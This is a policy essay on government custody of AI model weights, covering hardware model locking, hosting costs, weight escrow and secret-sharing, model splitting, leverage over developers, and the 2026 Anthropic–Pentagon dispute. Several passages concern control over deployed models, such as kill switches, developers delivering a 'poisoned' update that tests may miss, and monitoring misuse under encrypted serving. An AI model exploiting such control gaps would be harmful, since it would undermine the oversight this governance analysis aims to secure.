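With current chips, the weights stay encrypted outside the protected area only if the approved software encrypts them. Under model locking, the hardware would encrypt them whatever software the developer ran. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes a secure processor that controls everything entering and leaving each accelerator. During training, it encrypts any weights before they leave the chip. Approved chips decrypt them internally, so training can continue, but every checkpoint and backup is unreadable elsewhere.

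For public hosting, the approved chips would be those in the government's data centre. The start-up could store a checkpoint on its own computers without being able to run it. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues extend the idea in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), proposing to seal the accelerator and its secure processor in a case that erases their secret keys if anyone tampers with it. The owner, a regulator or a group of states could set the rules, such as allowing a model to run only with certain safeguards in place.

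Nobody has built this system yet. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites an estimate of one to five years of research for model locking, and manufacturers would then have to adapt their chips. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version would work, but expect that early versions may have to compromise on security. Even with the lock, the developer could misuse the model inside the approved environment, so the host would still have to monitor how it was used.

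A more extreme method is to build the weights into the chip. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), Taalas makes chips that each run a single model at about 17,000 tokens per second for each user. The government could keep such chips in a locked room, but every change to the built-in weights would require new chips. This method would suit a stable public service better than a product that its developer updates every month.

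### What hosting costs

The start-up's training run uses 90,000 accelerator-days. Serving the model on 200 accelerators for two years uses 146,000, or 1.6 times as many. The table prices both at the earlier rate of $2.50 an hour and adds the extra accelerators the host would need because protected hardware is slower.

| Use | Accelerators | Days | Accelerator-days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,000 | 90 | 90,000 | $5.4 million |
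| Serving, no protection | 200 | 730 | 146,000 | $8.8 million |
| Serving, protected, 3% loss | 206 | 730 | 150,380 | $9.0 million |
| Serving, protected, 35% loss | 308 | 730 | 224,840 | $13.5 million |

If the government provided unprotected hosting for free, its total contribution would rise from $5.4 million to about $14.2 million. This would be a large gift to the start-up, whose expected gross profit of $16 million already allows for the cost of serving. The government could instead charge commercial cloud rates, which would leave the start-up's finances much the same. It could also collect customers' payments itself, deduct the hosting charge and pass on the rest, but it would then have to run the start-up's billing too.

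A fixed hosting fee would soon be out of date, so a hosting agreement could link the fee to market prices and adjust it every few months. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an analysis by the research group Epoch AI in which the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the task. *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super* (Martindale, 2026) reports that the price of renting accelerators in Asia fell recently.

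Falling prices also put pressure on the host to replace its machines. vLLM (2026), a project that develops a free program for serving models, measured 7.8 times as much output per accelerator on Vera Rubin as on Nvidia's GB200 in one test. If the start-up's model gained as much, 26 new accelerators could do the work of 200 old ones. Public supercomputers often stay in service for five years or more. A start-up that had to stay on one while its competitors moved to newer chips could face much higher costs than they do, even if the government's original price was fair.

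The burden also depends on the size of the public system. The start-up's service would take up 200 accelerators, a fifth of a 1,000-accelerator machine, and researchers would lose that share for two years. Japan's planned national system, which Nvidia is developing with Noetra Corp., will have 27,500 Rubin accelerators, so the same service would use less than 1% of it. But a hundred hosted models that each needed 200 accelerators would take up most of that system.

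### Keeping the service fast and available

Most public supercomputers run jobs from a queue. A researcher may not mind if a job starts six hours late, but a customer waiting for an answer will leave within seconds. The host would have to reserve enough accelerators to meet the start-up's demand at its busiest hour, and keep them reserved day and night.

The host would also have to change how it does maintenance. A guarantee of 99.9% availability allows less than nine hours of downtime a year, but a centre that closes for one full day each month is down for 288 hours. The usual solution is to run the model at a second site as well. That requires spare accelerators, and the host would have to accept more copies of the weights in exchange for better reliability.

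Protected hardware can also make recovery slower. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-parameter model onto protected B300s with the standard software, and 8.4 seconds after they rewrote the loading program. A host that restarts dozens of servers after a power cut would want to make that change in advance. It would also need engineers on call at all hours, and many research centres do not have the staff, since covering a single post around the clock takes about five full-time people.

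Some foreign customers have legal reasons to keep their data in their own country, and the large commercial services let customers restrict where their requests are processed. A government that hosts the model at one national centre cannot offer this. Opening a site abroad would solve the problem but would put copies of the weights under another country's laws.

### Customers' questions on government machines

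A company might ask the hosted model about an unannounced merger, or a journalist might ask it about a leaked document. Many customers would not want the state to be able to read these requests, even if it promised not to read them.

Customers already worry about private hosts. Haslam (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* that some large users now insist on providers that keep no data, or on servers with no outside connection. A public host could agree to keep no data, but it could serve a customer who needs an isolated server only by sending a copy of the weights to that customer's building, so the start-up might have to give up those sales.

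The equipment that protects the weights can also protect users' questions. The Canadian company Cohere introduced such a service in September 2026. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that it hides customers' data from Cohere and from the cloud company that runs the machines. Cohere also plans to publish the serving software so that auditors can check that it does not record or leak anything. On a public host, a customer's program could check the attestation and send the question only if the approved software was running. The host could still limit outgoing traffic, because it can count the bytes in an encrypted answer without reading it.

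This privacy makes it harder to investigate misuse. According to Ansari, OpenAI by default keeps logs for 30 days to look for abuse, and customers need its approval for stricter settings. If neither the state nor the start-up can read the conversations, the safety filters have to run and block dangerous requests inside the protected area. Attestation could at least show the government that the promised filters were switched on. Before launch, the government and the start-up would have to decide whether a filter could ever report a customer, and publish their decision.

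### Changing the model later

The start-up will want to fix mistakes and add abilities after launch. To keep exclusive custody, the government would have to provide accelerators for fine-tuning as well as serving. If the start-up trained an improved version elsewhere and uploaded it, the best version of the model would already exist outside government custody.

The host could check that these machines were doing the agreed kind of work without reading the start-up's code. Heim and colleagues argue that compute providers can probably distinguish training from inference using technical data they already have. They add that providers would need to see a developer's code and data to confirm more detailed facts, such as whether the developer had run a particular safety test.

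Updates to the serving software need their own procedure, because any change alters the software's fingerprint and the key broker will reject the new version until someone approves it. For a routine improvement, the start-up and the host might take a week to review the code. An urgent security fix could not wait that long, so the agreement would need to name people on both sides who could approve a change within hours.

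Problems would also be harder to diagnose. Asad and Grunseid note that Nvidia's protected mode disables the tools that show in detail how an accelerator spends its time, because they could reveal protected data. The start-up could do much of this timing work on ordinary machines, with random numbers in place of the real weights. To find out why the model gave a bad answer, though, its engineers would need supervised access to the real model, and the host would have to provide it quickly enough for the start-up to keep its customers.

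## How would an escrow for model weights work?

Governments and companies have long used escrow to protect themselves in case a software supplier fails, and an escrow for model weights could work the same way. The agent holding the deposit would need new ways to test it, and the contract would have to specify who decides when a release is due. The start-up would keep its own copy, which the escrow would not control.

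### Ordinary software escrow

A business that licenses software usually gets a program it can run but not the source code, the text programmers need to repair or change it. If the supplier goes bankrupt, the program still works but nobody can fix it. *Software Source Code Escrow Agreements*, Baldia's practice note for lawyers, describes the usual remedy as a contract between the supplier, the customer and a neutral escrow agent.

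The supplier deposits the source code and anything else a competent engineer would need to run and change the software without help. If the agent has the facilities, it checks that the deposit is complete. The supplier then updates the deposit at fixed intervals, such as every 60 days, or whenever it releases a new version. If a release event occurs, the customer requests the deposit and may use it within the limits of a licence. If the contract ends without such an event, the agent returns the material.

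Source code escrow is cheap. Virginia's state technology agency, VITA, puts the fee at roughly $1,000 to $2,000 a year in its *Guidance on Source Code Escrow and Escrow Agreements* (2025), written for public bodies.

The UK Government's *Model Services Contract Guidance* (2025) recommends considering escrow for software that a supplier writes for the government but continues to own, and advises against it for standard products such as Microsoft Word. Several American states, though, require makers of voting machines to deposit their code. The start-up's model is a standard product in that anyone can buy access to it, so the government's main argument for a deposit would be that it paid for the training.

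### What the deposit must contain

Customers of a hosted model have no program of their own to fall back on, so the deposit has to be something the government can run straight away. It would need:

- the weights, at full precision and in any compressed version that the live service uses;
- the tokenizer, and the format in which the model expects its prompts;
- the configuration, which gives the number and size of the model's layers and the settings for generating answers;
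- the inference code, with the exact versions of the libraries and drivers it relies on;
- the safety filters, with their settings and the standing instructions that the start-up gives the model;
- documentation of the hardware requirements, installation steps, known faults, past test results and third-party licences.

The start-up could easily overlook the filters, because they are often separate programs. Without them, the government would run a less safe model than its hospitals had been using. If the start-up licensed a filter from another company, the government would need its own permission to use it.

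The items on this list are enough to run the model but not to improve it. VITA asks for documentation that would let an agency enhance the software without the supplier's help. To allow the same for a model, the escrow would also need the fine-tuning code and data, and perhaps a full training checkpoint.

Commercial escrow for AI already exists, but it mostly protects the work businesses build on a model, not the model's weights. Codekeeper's *AI Escrow* lets businesses recover their prompts and automated workflows if the underlying model is withdrawn, so they can move them to another model. The company also accepts model weights and training datasets, but a business that rents access to someone else's model usually has no weights to deposit.

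### Testing the deposit

An untested deposit may turn out to be useless on the day the government needs it. VITA lists seven checks for source code, from cataloguing the files to a final demonstration of the working software. An agent could adapt them for the start-up's model as follows:

1. List the files, confirm that the decryption keys work and record a fingerprint of each file.
2. Build the inference software on a clean machine with no internet connection, which exposes any missing library.
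3. Load the weights and run the model with its safety filters on.
4. Send the same prompts to this copy and to the live service, and compare the results.
5. Have the start-up correct any faults, then repeat the tests.

Changing even one weight would change the deposit's fingerprint, as with the software fingerprints used in attestation, so the agent can tell whether anyone has altered the deposit since it arrived. Virginia's checks also include comparing the program the agent builds with the one the customer runs. The start-up's customers have no copy to compare, because the model runs on the start-up's servers.

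A fingerprint also cannot show that the developer registered the right file. *Proof of Retention*, an essay about preserving retired models, points out that a developer could register and keep a file of zeros instead. It proposes having an outside auditor link the fingerprint to the real model. If the start-up served its customers from trusted execution environments, attestation could provide that link, as long as the approved software checked the weights' fingerprint before loading them.

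Otherwise the agent has to compare how the two copies behave. Rounding differences between chips can make the same weights produce slightly different text, so the agent should compare the probabilities each copy gives to possible next tokens. It can also run a benchmark. If the live service answered 810 of 1,000 questions correctly and the deposited copy answered 806, chance could explain the gap. A score of 700 would suggest a missing component or the wrong weights. The benchmark alone could miss that a slightly older version had been substituted, but comparing the probabilities would probably reveal it.

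A full day of testing on eight accelerators would cost $480 at the earlier rate of $2.50 an hour for each accelerator. Security is harder, since the escrow agent would hold another copy of the weights that someone could steal.

*Proof of Retention* describes a method that avoids this risk because it requires no extra copy. The developer keeps the weights and regularly publishes a short mathematical proof that it still has them. This would suit a government that only wanted the start-up not to delete an old model, but it would not help a hospital if the start-up closed down and nobody handed over the weights.

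### Keeping the deposit up to date

The UK Government recommends that the contract state how often the supplier must deposit new versions. If the start-up updates its model every month, two years of full deposits would take up about 19 terabytes. The agent could keep only the latest three versions. If the start-up fine-tuned the model using adapters, the agent could instead store the small adapter files.

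VITA's template contract gives the agent 30 days to verify each deposit, and the start-up would have released another version by then. The agent should therefore keep the last version that passed until the new one passes.

Deposits made during training would have to include the training code and data, because an unfinished model is of little use without them. The government would also need enough computing power to finish training the model.

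### When the agent should release the weights

Some release conditions are much easier to judge than others.

| Condition | Evidence | Likely time to establish | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insolvency | Public bankruptcy filing | Days | The start-up's creditors may object |
| Withdrawal of the service | Records of failed requests | Weeks | Some withdrawals are legitimate |
| Court finding of breach | Judgment | Months or years | The model may be out of date |
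| Official's finding of danger | The official's reasons and test results | Hours to weeks | The official works for the recipient |

An escrow agent can confirm a bankruptcy by looking up the court filing. The insolvency clause in the Genesis Mission agreements ends a failing developer's rights but, unlike an escrow, doesn't hand the weights to anyone. Bankruptcy law can interfere with a release, but US Congress' *Public Law 100-506* (1988) gives customers some protection. If a bankrupt company's trustee cancels a licence to its intellectual property, the customer can keep the rights it had just before the bankruptcy, as long as it keeps paying any royalties. VITA's *Bankruptcy of supplier* explains that this protection extends to escrow agreements that accompany a licence.

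The law covers trade secrets, so it would probably apply to weights that the start-up had kept confidential. Because it protects only rights that already exist, the government should get its licence when the start-up makes the deposit, even if it is not allowed to use the weights until later. The law also does not entitle the customer to updates from the bankrupt company. The government may want to pay the agent's fee itself, because VITA's *Source code escrow* warns that a bankrupt supplier may stop paying.

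Withdrawal is easy to measure if the contract sets a limit on downtime. Morgan Lewis' *SaaS Escrow Considerations (Part 2)* (2017) suggests using the availability targets that many contracts for hosted software already contain. For example, the agent could release the weights if the service were down for more than 36 hours in any 30 days, which is 5% of the time. The contract would also have to cover a start-up that kept the service running but replaced the model with a weaker one.

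The escrow clause should make exceptions for planned retirements with a suitable replacement and for shutdowns the government ordered. Without the second exception, a government could issue an order like the one that led Anthropic to disable two models in June 2026, then claim the weights because the service had stopped.

A court's finding of breach is the fairest test of whether the start-up broke a promise, because both sides can present evidence, but it is also the slowest. Baldia advises suppliers to limit this condition to serious breaches that affect the customer's use of the software, and to ask for time to fix them, usually 30 days.

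None of the common release events that Baldia lists depends on an official deciding that the software is dangerous. The start-up would have good reason to resist such a condition, since the official would work for the government that stood to receive the weights. Requiring a judge or an independent panel to confirm the finding would help. But releasing a dangerous model gives more people access to it, so this condition makes sense only if the government needs the weights to study the danger or build a defence. To stop the start-up from using the model, the government would need an order against the company.

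### Who decides a dispute

Escrow agents avoid deciding such questions themselves. Under the procedure Baldia describes, the customer notifies the agent in writing that a release event has occurred. The agent tells the supplier, usually within five business days, and the supplier then has about 30 days to object. If the supplier doesn't object, the agent releases the deposit. Otherwise, the agent keeps it until the parties agree or an arbitrator or court decides.

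A release could take about five weeks even if the start-up doesn't object, and a letter of objection could delay it for years. A sample clause on Law Insider, a library of contract terms, lets the agent wait after an objection until there is a final decision that nobody can appeal.

Baldia recommends shorter deadlines for critical software and separate rules for cases that need immediate access, such as bankruptcy. The start-up and the government could also appoint a technical arbitrator in advance and give them, say, 14 days to rule on whether the service was down. Questions about broken promises could still go to court.

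### What the recipient may do with the weights

Virginia's model contract gives the state a permanent, royalty-free licence and lets it share the source code with a support contractor. Baldia advises suppliers to ask for narrower terms that limit the customer to maintaining the software for its own internal business.

If the government wants to keep hospitals running, the licence could allow it to serve existing public users, fix faults, fine-tune the model and hire a company to host it. The licence could forbid the government from selling access to new customers, publishing the weights or using the model's answers to train a competitor. One server with eight accelerators would cost about $175,000 a year at the rate given earlier, and a busy service would need several. The government would also need engineers to run the service.

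The escrow agreement normally ends when the agent releases the deposit, so the government would receive no later versions. A mistaken release would be very hard to undo. If an appeal court ruled for the start-up a year later, the government could promise to delete the weights, but the start-up could not confirm that no copies remained. Releasing the weights only into a trusted execution environment would reduce this risk, because the government could use the model without getting a readable file.

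### Sharing the decryption key

The agent can store the weights encrypted, so that a thief who copies the file can't use it. But if the agent also has the key, it can decrypt them alone. Secret sharing divides the key so that several parties have to cooperate to recover it. In the 1990s the US government planned to divide the keys to encrypted telephones between two agencies.

For the start-up's model, the government, the start-up and the agent could each hold one share, with any two of the three able to recover the key. The method uses the fact that two points determine a straight line but one point does not. Suppose the secret key is 7. Software picks a random slope, in this case 3, and draws the line

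y = 7 + 3x (mod 17)

where "mod 17" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. Each party receives the value of y at a different x:

| Holder | x | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 1 | 7 + 3 × 1 = 10 |
| Start-up | 2 | 7 + 3 × 2 = 13 |
| Agent | 3 | 7 + 3 × 3 = 16 |

If the start-up refuses to cooperate after a valid release event, the government and the agent can combine the first and third shares. y rises by 6 between x = 1 and x = 3, so the slope is 6 ÷ 2 = 3. At x = 0, y is therefore 10 − 3 = 7, which is the key.

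The government can't learn anything about the key from its share alone. A key of 0 would fit its share with a slope of 10, a key of 1 with a slope of 9, and so on for all 17 possible keys. A real system uses a prime number almost 80 digits long in place of 17, so nobody could try every key.

Because any two of the three shares recover the key, the scheme still works if one party loses its share, and the start-up can't block a release alone. However, the government and the agent could collude to open the deposit early, so the agent has to be independent. The agent should also check, inside a protected environment, that the three shares lie on one line. Otherwise the start-up could hand out shares that recover the wrong key.

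*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests a similar rule for locked models, under which several parties would jointly authorise a release. In both cases the parties share control only until the first release, because whoever then has the complete key can decrypt the weights again without asking anyone.

### Splitting the model itself

To require consent every time the model runs, the parties would have to share control of the calculation as well. *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) proposed giving each party some of the model's layers. If the government held the first layer and the start-up held the rest, the government would process each input and send the result to the start-up, which would finish the calculation. During training, the start-up would also send corrections back so the government could update its layer.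 Either party could stop the model by refusing to do its part.

The start-up could try to escape this arrangement by retraining the missing layer. Martic and colleagues measured how difficult that would be with a ratio:

difficulty = training needed to restore a given performance ÷ training originally needed to reach it

A result near 0 means the missing part is easy to replace, while 1 means replacing it is no easier than starting again. The researchers trained two image-recognition networks, erased one part at a time and retrained them. In many cases, restoring full performance took about 40% of the original training, though lower levels of performance often returned much sooner. The number of weights in the missing part had little effect on how much retraining was needed. Game-playing systems were harder to repair, but keeping a record of the original system's play made repair much easier.

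If the 40% figure applied to the start-up's model, a replacement layer would cost about $2.2 million, which is well worth paying to keep a product with an expected gross profit of $16 million. The cost could be even lower, because the researchers tried only a few retraining methods. They didn't test language models, but they found that networks with shortcut connections between layers recovered partial performance more easily. This is discouraging because modern language models have such connections.

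Splitting the model also slows the service. A model of this size might pass 16,384 numbers between the two parties for every token. At two bytes each and 143,000 tokens a second, the link would have to carry about 37 gigabits a second. If each exchange added ten milliseconds, a 500-token answer would take five seconds longer.

### Calculating with hidden weights

Secure multi-party computation prevents either side from learning any of the weights. Software splits each weight into two random-looking shares, and each party calculates with its own share. For example, a weight of 7 could be split into shares of 12 and 12, because they add up to 24, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 17. To double the weight, each party doubles its share to 24 and again keeps the remainder, 7. Adding the two results gives 14, although neither party has seen the original weight. Multiplying two hidden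 numbers is harder because the parties have to exchange messages, and a language model does billions of multiplications for every token.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer. If the government and the start-up each held part of the key, both would have to help decrypt every answer.

Multi-party computation and homomorphic encryption protect weights much better than model splitting, but they need far more computing. Martic and colleagues (2018) put the overhead for each multiplication at more than 24 times for multi-party computation and more than 1,000 times for homomorphic encryption. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) cites a slowdown of about 100 times for even the best encrypted systems, based on work from 2019 to 2023. With that slowdown, the start-up's service would need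 20,000 accelerators instead of 200, and two years of hosting would cost about $880 million. Researchers have used both methods on small models, but at that cost neither is realistic for a 400-billion-parameter commercial service.

Trusted execution environments are much cheaper. Reuel and colleagues describe using them for shared control as hypothetical, but this worked on a small scale in the UK institute's test of an Anthropic model, where each side could approve or refuse the calculations. A permanent service could not wait for approval of every answer, so the two parties would have to approve the serving software instead.

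### The developer's own copy

These methods control only the copies they cover. Suppose the start-up promised to keep its safety filters on, then switched them off a year after launch. A court finds a breach, the agent releases the deposit and the government starts running the model with its filters. Hospitals now have a safe version, but the start-up can keep selling the unfiltered one from its own servers.

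To stop that service, the government would need some power over the start-up, such as a court order or a fine. Sharing the key to the deposit would not help, because the start-up can run its own copy without it. Joint control could restrain the start-up only if it applied to every usable copy.

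## What power does holding the weights give a government over the developer?

A government that holds the weights can run the model, test it and switch off its own copy without asking the developer or a judge. It can stop the developer's business only if the developer has no other copy. Even then, the developer may ignore a threat to switch the model off if the shutdown would hurt the government's own hospitals more than it would hurt the developer.

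### What a holder can do

Suppose the start-up promised universities a discount in return for its computing time, and stops giving the discount a year after launch. With only a contract, the government would write to the start-up and then sue, and the start-up would keep its income during the case. But a government that hosts the only copy of the weights could switch off the service the same day, and the start-up would have to go to court to get it restored. The start-up expects a gross profit of $16 million over two years, or about $22,000 a day, so waiting a month for a hearing would cost it about $660,000. A court might later award damages, but some customers would have left by then.

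The table sets out five powers. It shows what the government could physically do, although its licence might forbid some of it.

| Power | With only a contract | With the only copy | With a second copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the service | Needs the start-up's help or a court order | Can cut off every customer | Can stop only its own service |
| Refuse an update | Depends on the start-up to keep the old version running | Can keep every customer on the old version | Can keep its own users on the old version |
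| Inspect and test | Can send questions, but needs permission for anything deeper | Can run any test on the live model | Can run any test on the deposited version |
| Run the model itself | No | Yes | Yes |
| Release the weights | No | Yes | Yes |

A government that runs the model from its own copy of the weights can refuse the developer's updates. This is useful to a hospital that has spent three months checking one version. If the developer hosts the model, it can replace that version overnight, and the hospital may notice only when the answers change. If the government runs the model, the hospital can keep the version it checked until it has tested the new one.

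A government that holds the weights can also test the model more thoroughly than a customer can. It can examine the calculations inside the network as well as the answers, and it can fine-tune a copy to check whether safety training is hiding a dangerous ability. It doesn't have to tell the developer what it is looking for. If the government has only a second copy, though, it may be testing a version that the developer has since updated.

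A government with a second copy of the weights can seriously damage the start-up's business only by releasing them. Once the weights were public, any cloud company could sell access to the model for little more than the cost of the chips. But the government could do this only once and could never undo it, and foreign rivals would get the model too. So the start-up would probably not believe a threat to release the weights in a dispute over university discounts.

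### When a threat works

A threat to withdraw the model works only if losing access would hurt the developer more than obeying would, and if carrying out the threat would not hurt the government more than it helps.

In the discount dispute, suppose that keeping the promise would cost the start-up $3 million over the second year, when it expects $8 million in gross profit. If the government has the only copy, refusing puts the whole $8 million at risk, so the start-up should give in if it thinks there is more than a 37.5% chance ($3 million divided by $8 million) that the government will switch the model off for good. If the start-up has its own copy, it can refuse and keep the $3 million, because it can serve its customers from its own machines and loses nothing when the government stops using the deposit.

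The second condition depends on who else uses the model. If 2,000 hospital doctors used it to draft letters and each saved half an hour a day, valued at $80 an hour, a suspension would cost the hospitals $80,000 a day, nearly four times what the start-up would lose. After 38 days the hospitals would have lost more than the $3 million that the universities stood to gain. The start-up's own losses would not reach $3 million until day 137.

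The start-up could make the same calculation and wait for the government to give up. It might lose more than estimated if customers left for good, but the hospitals might also lose more, because the estimate leaves out any harm to patients. A ministry that used the model to process benefit claims could face complaints within days of a shutdown. The more public services depend on the model, the harder it is for the government to carry out a threat to switch it off.

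Because the government hosts the only copy, it could reduce this problem by cutting off the start-up's commercial customers while still serving the hospitals, paying the hospitals' usual fees into an account until the parties settled. The hosting agreement would have to allow this and stop the start-up from retaliating by withholding a decryption key.

The government could instead keep a substitute ready. If the hospitals could switch to another company's model in ten days, the interruption would cost them $800,000, and the government could then leave the start-up's model off indefinitely. But the substitute would cost money every year, even without a dispute, and the hospitals would have to test both models.

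### Vernon's obsolescing bargain

Raymond Vernon, a Harvard economist, described a similar shift in power in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a book about multinational companies. A government that wants a foreign company to open a copper mine has to offer generous terms, because the company can still invest elsewhere. Once the company has paid for the mine and it is producing copper, the government no longer needs to attract the investment, and the company can't move the mine. The original terms start to look too generous, and the government asks for higher taxes or a share of the business. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain.

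With public compute, the state is the investor. It has the most power before it lends its accelerators, and by day 91 it has spent $5.4 million that it can't recover. Like the host government in Vernon's account, the start-up then no longer needs the investment, so it can ask for better terms or leave.

The state's position is worse than the mining company's in one respect. The host government may not know how to run the mine without the company, but a start-up that has copied the weights no longer needs the state.

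Exclusive custody reverses the roles again. The start-up's engineers put years of work into a model they can't move, on machines the start-up doesn't own. Like the host governments Vernon describes, the state could then demand better terms, in this case by raising the hosting fee once the model had paying customers. The start-up would therefore want the fee and the grounds for suspension fixed before training began.

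The start-up would still have some protection. Oil companies often kept control of refining and sales abroad, so a government that seized an oil field still had to find buyers for the oil. The start-up would similarly keep its engineers, its fine-tuning data and its knowledge of what customers want. A government that drove the start-up away would have a model that nobody was improving, and would lose power over the start-up as the model aged.

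### Williamson's hostages

The economist Oliver Williamson's *Credible Commitments* (1983) considers a supplier that buys equipment it can use only to serve one customer. The supplier loses out if the customer cancels, so the customer can reassure it by pledging a "hostage", something valuable that the customer forfeits if it cancels. If the hostage is worth as much to the customer as the supplier stands to lose, the customer will cancel only when it gains more from cancelling than the supplier loses.

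In the hypothetical case, the state is the supplier and has spent $5.4 million on training, so the start-up should stand to lose about that much if it breaks its promises.

The best pledge is worth a lot to the giver and little to the receiver. Williamson also warned that a supplier that wants to keep the pledge has a reason to provoke a cancellation, or to claim that one has happened. In his example, a king who loves two daughters equally and has to send one as a hostage does better to send the ugly one, because the other side will be less tempted to keep her.

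A useful model fails this test. To see how badly, suppose that $1 million of the start-up's $8 million in second-year gross profit comes from the hospitals:

| Pledge | What the start-up loses after a breach | What the government gains |
|---|---|---|
| The only copy, which the government may then use | $8 million | At least $1 million, and more if it takes over the other customers |
| A deposit copy, which the government may use in hospitals | $1 million | $1 million |
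| The only copy, which the government can stop but not use | $8 million | Nothing, and the hospitals lose the model |
| A $5.4 million bond that goes to a charity | $5.4 million | Nothing |

The deposit copy is a poor hostage for two reasons. First, the start-up would still have its model after the agent released the deposit. It would lose only the hospitals' business, worth $1 million, which is much less than the $5.4 million it received. Second, the hospitals would save that $1 million, so the health ministry would have a reason to look for a breach.

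The third pledge comes closest to Williamson's ideal. If both sides had to approve every launch, the government could refuse to run the model but could not use it alone. However, if the start-up went bankrupt, the hospitals would lose the model unless an escrow agent could approve launches in its place.

The bond avoids both problems, and nobody has to guard any weights. But a start-up that can't afford $5.4 million of computing probably can't set aside $5.4 million in cash either. An insurer might guarantee the bond for a yearly fee, but only if it trusted the start-up to keep its promises.

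### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The 2026 dispute over Anthropic's contract terms also tested who controls a model after its developer has delivered it. The American military had been using Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national security work, since March 2025. It accessed them through other companies' platforms, under a usage policy that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the policy was "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic had no technical way to enforce it and could not see the military's prompts.

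In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace these restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called the two threats contradictory in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), because one treated the company as a danger and the other treated its product as essential. He refused the demand and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

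On February 27, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain label. Hegseth also told military contractors to stop doing any business with Anthropic, an order the government later conceded had no legal basis.

#### The argument over a kill switch

The Pentagon's written case rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael argued that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also argued that Anthropic's contract terms amounted to a veto over how the military used the model.

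According to the law firm Jones Walker, the appeals court in Washington, D.C. asked the parties whether, and how, Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) answered on April 22 that there was "no back door or remote kill switch". It said that once a model was running in a secure government system, Anthropic's staff could not log in to change it or switch it off. It added that the model would not change by itself and that the government could test each new model before using it. Anthropic accepted that it could influence a model before deployment.

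This evidence came from one side, but the government did not rebut it in the California case, and the government's argument changed. On March 17, Michael warned in a court declaration that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation, but a week later wrote only about the risk from updates. By the summer, government lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version, and that Anthropic's access to models already in use was not the Pentagon's real concern.

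Their remaining worry is reasonable for any government that hosts a model. The government can refuse an update, but it can't safely accept one unless its tests would catch a deliberate fault. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May. Judge Lin was less worried about Anthropic in particular, because many other military software suppliers could also hide something in an update.

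#### What the courts decided

The Pentagon had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It won in California on August 27. Judge Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it in public, and that the label did not fit the first law, which was about covert sabotage. Agencies could still drop Anthropic through lawful means.

On September 25, the appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the second law by two votes to one. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis from a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority considered what a supplier does, not its motives. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority accepted that built-in restrictions and the unresolved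 contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that a supplier's open and honest enforcement of its terms was not the kind of risk the law covered.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on November 20 that he expected the court to agree, because it had overturned several similar rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. For now, one court has struck down the label under the first law and another has upheld it under the second.

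#### Control over the copy and control over the company

The dispute is good evidence that whoever runs the machines controls the copy on them. On the day of Trump's order, the agency that manages a shared AI service for the government suspended every Anthropic model on it, and the federal personnel office blocked access to Claude. Neither agency needed a judge's approval, and a temporary court order came four weeks later. Judge Lin did not rule until August that the Pentagon and eight other agencies had acted unlawfully. A government that hosted the start-up's only copy could cut off access to it just as quickly, and a month without customers might ruin a small company.

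Running Claude gave the Pentagon very little power over Anthropic. The company had its own copies and many other customers, so the Pentagon could not change Anthropic's mind by switching off the military's version. Hegseth instead threatened Anthropic's other business and raised the possibility of compelling the company by law. The government is in a similar position with OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos.

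Even the larger threat did not meet the first condition. Anthropic later estimated that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", but it still refused to drop the two restrictions. It told the Pentagon that removing them would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had started the company. A government that considers only the developer's lost profit may therefore overestimate how well its threat will work.

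The Pentagon also had trouble with the second condition. Hegseth labelled Claude a security risk but required Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months, which suggests that stopping at once would have disrupted the military too much. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* reported that Claude was in use in the conflict with Iran while the case went on. Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, and Newsday reports that OpenAI made a deal with the military after the Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's $200 million contract. Having another supplier made it feasible for the Pentagon to carry out its threat, but the military still needed time to switch.

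The Pentagon fought hard over contract terms that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce. One likely reason is that breaking them would have exposed the Pentagon and its contractors to legal claims. Another is that the Pentagon would eventually want a newer model. Anthropic trains each new Claude model as a complete replacement for the old one, so it could refuse to supply the next model even though it could not control the one the Pentagon already had.

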